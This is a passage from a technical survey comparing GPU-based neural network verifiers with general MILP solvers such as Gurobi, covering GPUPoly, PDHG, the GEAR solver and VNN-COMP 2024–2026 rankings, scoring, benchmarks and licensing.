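On two larger networks, changing only the bounding method helped less. On the network with 16,643 ReLUs, GPU bounds cut the mean time from 1,314 seconds to 842, and the remaining changes cut it to 211. On the network with 49,411 ReLUs, the mean fell from 1,461 seconds to 1,249 and then to 667. Many runs still reached the time limit, so these means understate each improvement, but faster bounding with the old branching rule and old pre-activation bounds clearly did not account for the whole speed-up.

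### The same relaxation on a CPU and a GPU

Replacing Gurobi with a dual method changes the algorithm as well as the chip. A purer hardware test would run the same algorithm on a CPU and a GPU. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) came close to this. It presents GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, the propagation method similar to CROWN. Both programs compute the same relaxation and verified the same number of images, without branching.

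The table shows the median time per image. DeepPoly ran on a 14-core processor and GPUPoly on a V100, a data-centre GPU. The last column gives the ratio of the two medians.

| Network | Training | DeepPoly | GPUPoly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | normal | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 920 |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | normal | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,020 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 500 | normal | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,870 |
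| MNIST, ConvBig | for provable robustness | 12 s | 0.537 ms | 22,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | for provable robustness | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | for provable robustness | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

The paper's text reports a speed-up of up to 250 times for normally trained networks, which does not match the paper's medians. Even the smaller of the two figures would be a large gain, but two changes in the program contributed to it.

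One of them is early termination. GPUPoly first runs interval arithmetic and skips the backward pass for any neuron that the intervals already show to be stable. Networks trained for provable robustness have few unstable neurons, which explains why their ratios are so much higher. On the same chip and with the same residual architecture, ResNet18, GPUPoly took a median of 397 seconds when the network had been trained on adversarial examples and 16.9 milliseconds when it had been trained for provable robustness.

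The other change is in how the program stores convolutional layers. A neuron in such a layer depends only on a small window of the layer before. If the window is W positions wide at one layer, it is

(W − 1)·s + f

positions wide at the previous one, where f is the width of the filter and s is the step between filter positions. Starting from one neuron, a filter of width 3 and step 1 gives a window of 3, and a filter of width 2 before it gives (3 − 1) + 2 = 4. GPUPoly stores only the coefficients inside the window, as a dense block that the GPU can multiply efficiently. DeepPoly on the CPU also skips the zeros, but it stores the position of every coefficient separately, which prevents the processor from handling several at once.

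Using a GPU without such changes did not work well. Müller and colleagues report that a full version of CROWN in standard deep-learning software ran out of memory on most of their networks. On normally trained networks, where early termination helps least, the chip and the program together gave a speed-up of about 1,000 times. Müller and colleagues estimate that a GPU offers at least ten times more parallelism than a modern CPU. If the true figure is not far above ten, most of the speed-up must have come from the program.

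By contrast, moving β-CROWN from a CPU to a GPU barely changed the number of images it decided on Xu, Zhang and Du's six small fully connected classifiers.

### Tuning the solver and the verifier

A commercial solver has hundreds of settings, including how aggressively it presolves and cuts. Its defaults have to work for scheduling and logistics as well as for neural networks. A specialized verifier's developers choose its defaults for verification, often using the same benchmarks on which they report results.

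The oval20 comparison probably involves uneven tuning. Zhang and colleagues specify how quickly their optimizer adjusts α and β, and they use different values for oval20 than for the other benchmarks. They mention no special settings for Gurobi, so it probably ran on its defaults. Tuning would have to make α-CROWN+MIP 2.8 times faster on Base to match β-CROWN's mean time, and 82 times faster to match GCP-CROWN's. A few hard properties could account for the 2.8-fold difference.

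Settings also affect the speed of specialized verifiers. De Palma and colleagues reduced the mean time on Wide from 230 to 166 seconds by letting the program choose how many iterations to run at each node. β-CROWN has two different published results on Base. In the earlier one, it needed about 510,000 branches per property and took a tenth as long as the original BaBSR. In Zhang and colleagues' table, it needed 208,018 branches and took a twentieth as long. Differences in the program or its settings evidently changed the speed-up by a factor of about two, which is similar to the whole gain from GPU bounds on Base in the controlled test.

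### Linear programming without simplex

General-purpose solvers could also move to GPUs if they relied on first-order methods for linear programs instead of simplex, because these methods need only matrix-vector products. The best known is the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which is the basis of the solver PDLP.

Suppose the task is to minimize c·x subject to A·x ≤ b, with every coordinate of x inside a given range. PDHG keeps a point x and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 for each constraint. It repeats two steps, with step sizes τ and σ:

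1. Move x by −τ·(c + Aᵀλ), then clip each coordinate to its range.
2. Add σ·(A·(2·x_new − x_old) − b) to λ, then replace negative entries with zero.

If x violates a constraint, that constraint's multiplier grows, which pushes x back towards the feasible region in the next round. The method never factorizes a matrix, so it suits a GPU.

The earlier example of a split constraint shows how this works. The task was to minimize −x1 − 0.5·x2, with both inputs between −1 and 1 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Start from x = (0, 0) and λ = 0, with both step sizes equal to 0.5. Step 1 moves x to (0.5, 0.25). In step 2, the point 2·x_new − x_old is (1, 0.5), whose coordinates add up to 1.5, so λ becomes 0.75. The lower bound for a given λ is

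−|λ − 1| − |λ − 0.5|,

which rises from −1.5 at λ = 0 to −0.5 at λ = 0.75. This is already the optimum of the linear program, although x still violates the constraint. Large programs may need thousands of rounds.

As with β-CROWN's multipliers, any λ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can stop PDHG early. It can also start from the parent node's multipliers, an advantage barrier methods lack.

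A MILP solver needs more than approximate solutions to its linear programs. Gomory cuts, for example, require the equations that simplex produces at a corner, while PDHG stops at an approximate point that is usually not a corner. The solver also has thousands of related linear programs in its search tree. PDLP speeds up the solution of one large program, according to *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), whereas commercial solvers run their tree search in parallel on CPU threads.

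A fast GPU method for the linear programs, such as PDHG, would mainly give a general solver something that specialized verifiers already have, because β-CROWN can reach the same bound as the linear program on a GPU when l and u are fixed. The general solver could still have an advantage from its presolve and cuts, but only if it could produce the cuts without running simplex often.

### GPU bound propagation as a general solver

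GEAR turns bound propagation from neural network verification into a solver for nonlinear optimization problems. The variables must be continuous and have finite ranges, but the objective and constraints can contain products, quotients, logarithms and trigonometric functions.

Ordinary verification needs a lower bound over a box of inputs. An optimization problem adds constraints that the bound must account for. For example, the minimum of x on [0, 1] subject to x ≥ 1/2 is 1/2, but a bound that ignores the constraint stays at 0 on every box that contains 0, however often the solver splits. GEAR adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ, as β-CROWN does for splits. With λ = 1, the objective becomes x + (1/2 − x) = 1/2, so the bound is exact.

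For each nonlinear constraint, bound propagation finds a linear function that never exceeds the nonlinear one on the box. GEAR then combines these linear functions using multipliers, processing thousands of boxes at once. It improves the multipliers by gradient steps and also tries values from a batched version of PDHG, keeping whichever give the highest bound. This applies first-order linear programming to many small problems in a search tree, which is what a GPU-based MILP solver would need. Zhou and colleagues' ablation has no separate row for PDHG, so its contribution is unknown.

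GEAR was compared with six global solvers on 505 problems, with a limit of 180 seconds. The other solvers used all 16 threads of an eight-core processor, and each ran with settings tuned on 40 of the problems. GEAR also had a high-end GPU, the RTX 5090. GEAR solved 421 problems, against 401 for Gurobi, 364 for SCIP and 297 for BARON. It solved 38 that Gurobi did not solve, and Gurobi solved 18 that GEAR did not.

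GEAR was usually slower than the other solvers on problems that both could solve. The fastest of the other solvers had a median time of a few hundredths of a second, compared with 4 to 29 seconds for GEAR, which takes a few seconds to start. GEAR did not overtake Gurobi in the number of problems solved until after 35 seconds.

Its lead came from problems with few constraints and complicated functions. It solved 322 of the 330 problems with at most 20 constraints, but none with more than 1,000 variables. On large structured models, such as water networks, the solvers based on linear programs remained stronger. In verification, by contrast, bound propagation has its greatest advantage on large networks. A likely reason is that a neural network has a simple box of inputs and a regular sequence of layers, while the large optimization models have many interacting constraints. The GPU's advantage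 in verification therefore depends heavily on the structure of neural networks.

The ablation also shows how much GEAR relies on methods from general solvers. Bound propagation with an attack program solved none of the 505 problems, partly because this version kept no feasible solutions to compare its bounds with. Adding presolve and other CPU components brought the total to 219. A GPU search for feasible solutions added 50, and 97 more came from bounds that use the constraints. Tighter relaxations and a better branching rule added the last 55. GEAR solved 293 of the 421 problems it solved in total without branching.

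GEAR cannot replace Gurobi on the big-M encoding, because it does not accept integer variables. Zhou and colleagues did not test it on neural network verification. Their results make a GPU-based general solver more plausible but do not show that one would catch up with specialized verifiers.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies hardware, bounds, branching and cuts independently. A full test would run one set of properties on one machine, with the same pre-activation bounds from α-CROWN in every run, and would switch four things separately:

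- the chip, with the same bounding program compiled for a CPU and for a GPU
- the bounding method, either bound propagation or the full linear program, with PDHG as the linear-programming method on both chips
- the branching rule, either FSB or reliability branching from MILP solvers
- cuts from a MILP solver, either present or absent

This gives 16 combinations. Running them all on the 300 oval20 properties with a one-hour limit would take at most 4,800 hours, or 200 days on one machine. That is far less than the 22 years of CPU time that Salman and colleagues used to measure the convex relaxation barrier. Each combination should be tuned on separate properties, and the results should include the time and node count of every run, so that a few timeouts cannot dominate the averages. Adding a standard MILP solver, tuned the same way, would show how much of the remaining gap comes from its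 presolve and simplex method.

Comparing all 16 combinations would also measure how the changes interact. On Base, reducing the compute per node gave a 2.8-fold speed-up without cuts and an 82-fold speed-up with them, so testing one change at a time cannot show how much each contributes. The experiment would also need larger networks, because CPLEX could not generate cuts in time for the largest classifiers and GPU memory limits the number of nodes per batch.

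## What the competitions and the solver licences explain

The organisers of the annual VNN-COMP competition run every verifier themselves, on the same problems and on machines that cost the same to rent, which avoids one weakness of the comparisons in research papers. But each team submits a complete program, so the rankings don't separate the contributions of the solver, the bounds and the GPU. The competition reports also list the licences each verifier needs, which helps test the simpler explanation that researchers gave up general solvers because of their licences.

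### How the competition scores a verifier

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines, as described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The first has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, the second has 32 cores and a GPU with 24 GB of memory, and the third has 8 cores and an older GPU. A team that wants a GPU therefore gives up at least half of the 64 cores that a MILP solver could have used.

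A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. A wrong answer loses 150 points, which cancels 15 correct answers. The organisers then rescale each benchmark's points to give the best team 100 and add up the results, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

The organisers have awarded no bonus for speed since 2024, but the time limits still favour fast verifiers. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its limits, which are supposed to add up to at most six hours. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the average limit was 141 seconds per instance. α-CROWN+MIP had an hour per property on oval20 and averaged up to 336 seconds. A verifier that needs five minutes would score nothing on most of the competition's instances.

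### Where Gurobi appears in the rankings

The latest competition took place in Lisbon in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 2,279, followed by PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. The first three places were the same in the smaller extended track, which contains the benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for.

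The table adds the 2024 rankings from Brix, Bak and colleagues' *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* and the 2025 rankings. "GPU" means that the team chose a machine with a GPU, and "CPU" means that it chose the 64-core machine.

| Verifier | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | External licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1, GPU | 1, GPU | 1, GPU | Gurobi |
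| NeuralSAT | 8, GPU | 2, GPU | 4, GPU | Gurobi |
| PyRAT | 2, CPU | 3, CPU | 3, GPU | its developer's own |
| CORA | 7, GPU | 4, GPU | 6, GPU | MATLAB |
| NNV | 5, CPU | 5, GPU | 5, GPU | MATLAB |
| nnenum | 4, CPU | 6, CPU | 11, CPU | none (Gurobi optional) |
| SobolBox | – | 7, CPU | 12, CPU | none |
| Marabou | 3, CPU | – | – | none (Gurobi optional) |
| NeVer2 | 6, GPU | – | – | none |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2, GPU | Gurobi |
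| Bright | – | – | 7, GPU | Gurobi |
| n2v | – | – | 8, GPU | none |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 9, CPU | none |
| ACT | – | – | 10, GPU | none (Gurobi optional) |
| Agate | – | – | 13, GPU | none |

The licence column is based on the teams' descriptions, which sometimes differ from the reports' summary tables. The 2026 summary table, for example, lists no licence for Vibecheck or Bright, but both teams name Gurobi in their descriptions.

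The top two verifiers of 2025 use Gurobi for different jobs. α,β-CROWN needs it only for certain benchmarks. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can run α-CROWN+MIP, which leaves the whole search to Gurobi. NeuralSAT runs its own clause-learning search and uses Gurobi to solve linear programs within that search.

Two of the 2026 newcomers also include a MILP solver. Bright, from the University of Kent, runs branch and bound on a GPU and can pass some subproblems to the solver. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, optimized slopes, MILP solving and a GPU search. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck came within 3 percent of the winner's score, which suggests that other teams can now match the strength of specialized verifiers fairly quickly.

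Running on a GPU machine did not guarantee a high place. In 2024, verifiers on the 64-core machine finished second to fifth, and three of the four verifiers on GPU machines took the last three places. In 2026, the top eight verifiers all ran on GPU machines. PyRAT switched from the 64-core machine to a GPU machine that year and stayed third.

### A contest without a plain MILP solver

None of the verifiers entered between 2024 and 2026 simply handed every problem to a MILP solver. The rankings therefore compare specialized verifiers, some of which call a general solver for part of the work, and do not show how far behind a well-tuned Gurobi with good pre-activation bounds would be.

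Zhang and colleagues' results with α-CROWN+MIP suggest that a plain MILP entrant might have done respectably on two of the 2021 benchmarks. The 2026 benchmarks would probably be harder for it. Five of the 24 in the main track use networks with at most 35,000 parameters, a size at which a MILP solver can be competitive. These five contain 1,458 of the 3,373 instances but account for only about a fifth of the total score. Most of the 1,458 come from safeNLP, which tests sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved every instance in the five benchmarks, so a MILP solver could at best have tied with them there.

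The solver would have little chance on large networks. The cifar100 and tinyimagenet benchmarks allow 100 seconds per instance, but CPLEX had failed to solve even the root linear program for these networks in 200 seconds. At least four other benchmarks include sigmoid, softmax or trigonometric functions, which a MILP can only approximate.

Many instances can be solved without branching. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant by Konstantin Kaulen, runs an attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, with no branching. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances, or 46 percent, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. A better branching rule or stronger cuts could not have increased the number solved among SuperSimple's 1,551, so the differences between search methods mattered mainly for the rest.

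### Who proposes the benchmarks

Participants can propose benchmarks and vote on which ones enter the main track. In 2026, the α,β-CROWN team had proposed or co-proposed 7 of the 24 main-track benchmarks, including cifar100, tinyimagenet and the vision transformers. Researchers from Stony Brook University, where Vibecheck was developed, had proposed three, and the teams behind NeuralSAT, CORA and SuperSimple had proposed one each. More than half of the main track came from groups with a verifier in the competition.

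Proposing benchmarks could give a team an advantage, because it knows its own benchmarks well and may choose problems that suit its methods. The scores show little sign that this decided first place. α,β-CROWN got the full 100 points on each of the 17 benchmarks that other people had proposed. It scored 644 on its own seven, slightly less than Vibecheck's 646.

The advantage may have widened α,β-CROWN's lead over lower-ranked verifiers. It led PyRAT by an average of 38 points on its own team's benchmarks and 16 points on the others. These averages don't prove bias, since the team's benchmarks may be harder. The team removed images from cifar100 that plain CROWN could verify, which eliminated easy points for every verifier based on bound propagation, including its own.

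One benchmark was biased against the winner, α,β-CROWN. Kaulen built it from image classifiers trained for provable robustness and chose instances by how long α,β-CROWN needed for them. α,β-CROWN had failed to solve 18 of the 60 instances in 1,000 seconds. In the competition it still solved 38, more than any other entrant. Vibecheck solved 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

The choice of benchmarks affects the results of general solvers more than the order of the top entrants. A MILP solver can do little with large image classifiers under short time limits, and the small fully connected networks on which MIPVerify did well account for a limited share of the score. A competition with more of these small networks and a one-hour limit would test general solvers more fairly, but its results would be less relevant to the networks that people most want to verify.

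Tuning also affects the ranking. Teams may choose different settings for each benchmark, and they do so before the organisers publish the final test instances. NeuralSAT's developers say it runs without such tuning.

### Wrong answers and borderline counterexamples

The organisers can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but they do not check proofs. If one verifier reports that a property holds and another reports a violation, the second must provide a valid counterexample. A false claim that a property holds is therefore penalised only if another verifier finds a counterexample.

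SobolBox samples inputs and looks for the highest and lowest outputs, so its claim that a property holds is only a well-supported guess. It still earned full points for 204 such claims in 2026, 115 of them on the ACAS Xu networks.

The vision transformer scores should also be read with caution. ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while no other verifier proved more than α,β-CROWN's 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed most instances with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers. The scores therefore can't confirm whether ACT's result is a real advance.

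General solvers can contribute to such errors. In 2024, Marabou handled the transformer networks by computing bounds and then encoding the problem for Gurobi. Brix and colleagues report that Gurobi could return "infeasible", meaning that no counterexample exists, on problems where the researchers expected one. The Marabou team was still investigating the cause. These problems contain softmax and products of variables, which ordinary MILPs do not, so the error does not show that Gurobi is unreliable on the big-M encoding.

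Penalties can change the ranking. In 2026, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 86 of them on safeNLP. It solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances correctly but scored zero on the benchmark because the penalties exceeded the points it earned. If it had answered "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

Borderline counterexamples caused a dispute in 2025 because some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another (Wu, 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*). The organisers computed one ranking with no tolerance for such differences and another with a small tolerance. The two rankings differed only in that NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place. Neither is a MILP-based verifier, so the dispute doesn't affect the comparison with general solvers.

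A tolerance can force the organisers to accept contradictory answers. Suppose the true minimum of f is 0.00005, so the property f > 0 holds. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the minimizing input would still count as a violation. One verifier could then prove the property while another submitted this input as a counterexample.

For 2026, the organisers stopped applying a tolerance to the input and began checking the output on a fixed software version. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the verifier still gets its 10 points, but they do not penalise other verifiers for proving the property.

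### Whether licences explain the decline

Gurobi and CPLEX are commercial products, but their vendors have long offered free licences to academics and free editions that accept only small models. Licensing is therefore a greater obstacle for companies and for anyone who wants to run a verifier on many rented machines. VNN-COMP also requires each team to supply scripts that install its verifier automatically and obtain any licence it needs. A licence tied to one computer is awkward under this rule because the organisers run the verifier on their own cloud machines.

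The first two verifiers in both 2025 and 2026 used Gurobi, which we would not expect if these difficulties had driven researchers away from general solvers. The best entrant that needed no external licence came sixth in 2025 and eighth in 2026. However, NeuralSAT came last in 2024 despite having a Gurobi licence.

The controlled experiments are stronger evidence against the claim that licence costs explain why MILP solvers lost ground. De Palma et al. and Zhang et al. both ran Gurobi, a commercial solver, and it was still slower than specialized verifiers on most of their networks. Its price therefore cannot explain the difference in running time.

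Developers have also reduced their dependence on solvers for reasons other than licences. For example, the α,β-CROWN team said that BICCOS, which it added in 2024, generates cuts without an external MIP solver so that it can scale to large networks.

Solver licences make results harder to reproduce. In 2026, the organisers published their evaluation platform so that anyone can rerun the competition on a local server, but reproducing all of α,β-CROWN's benchmark results still requires a Gurobi licence. The competition runs each verifier only as its team submitted it, so the scores do not show how many points α,β-CROWN would lose without Gurobi.

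### Open-source solvers

A user can avoid the licence by switching to an open-source solver, but this can make verification much slower. In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify on images of handwritten digits with three solvers. It averaged 3.52 seconds per image with Gurobi and 18.92 seconds, 5.4 times as long, with the open-source solver Cbc. With GLPK, which is also open source, it timed out on almost 4 percent of the images.

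These figures are old and come from one kind of small problem. Gurobi spent most of its time computing bounds, so the test is weak evidence of how the solvers compare on a large search tree. But even a fivefold slowdown is small compared with the gap between general solvers and specialized verifiers on large networks.

Some recent verifiers use open-source solvers only for linear programs. One of them, n2v, uses HiGHS to solve these in batches. Its developers at Vanderbilt University wrote n2v as a Python version of their earlier verifier, NNV, which requires MATLAB, to make it easier for others to adopt. In 2026, n2v solved 1,677 instances and NNV solved 1,991. The two programs differ in more than their linear-programming solvers, so the gap does not measure the quality of HiGHS.

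nnenum uses GLPK by default and can use Gurobi instead. It solved every instance of two 2026 benchmarks, one with networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts and one with a controller for taxiing aircraft. Ladner and colleagues list no required licence for nnenum, so on these problems a free program matched the top-ranked verifiers. On the large image classifiers in cifar100 and tinyimagenet, it does not appear in the results at all.
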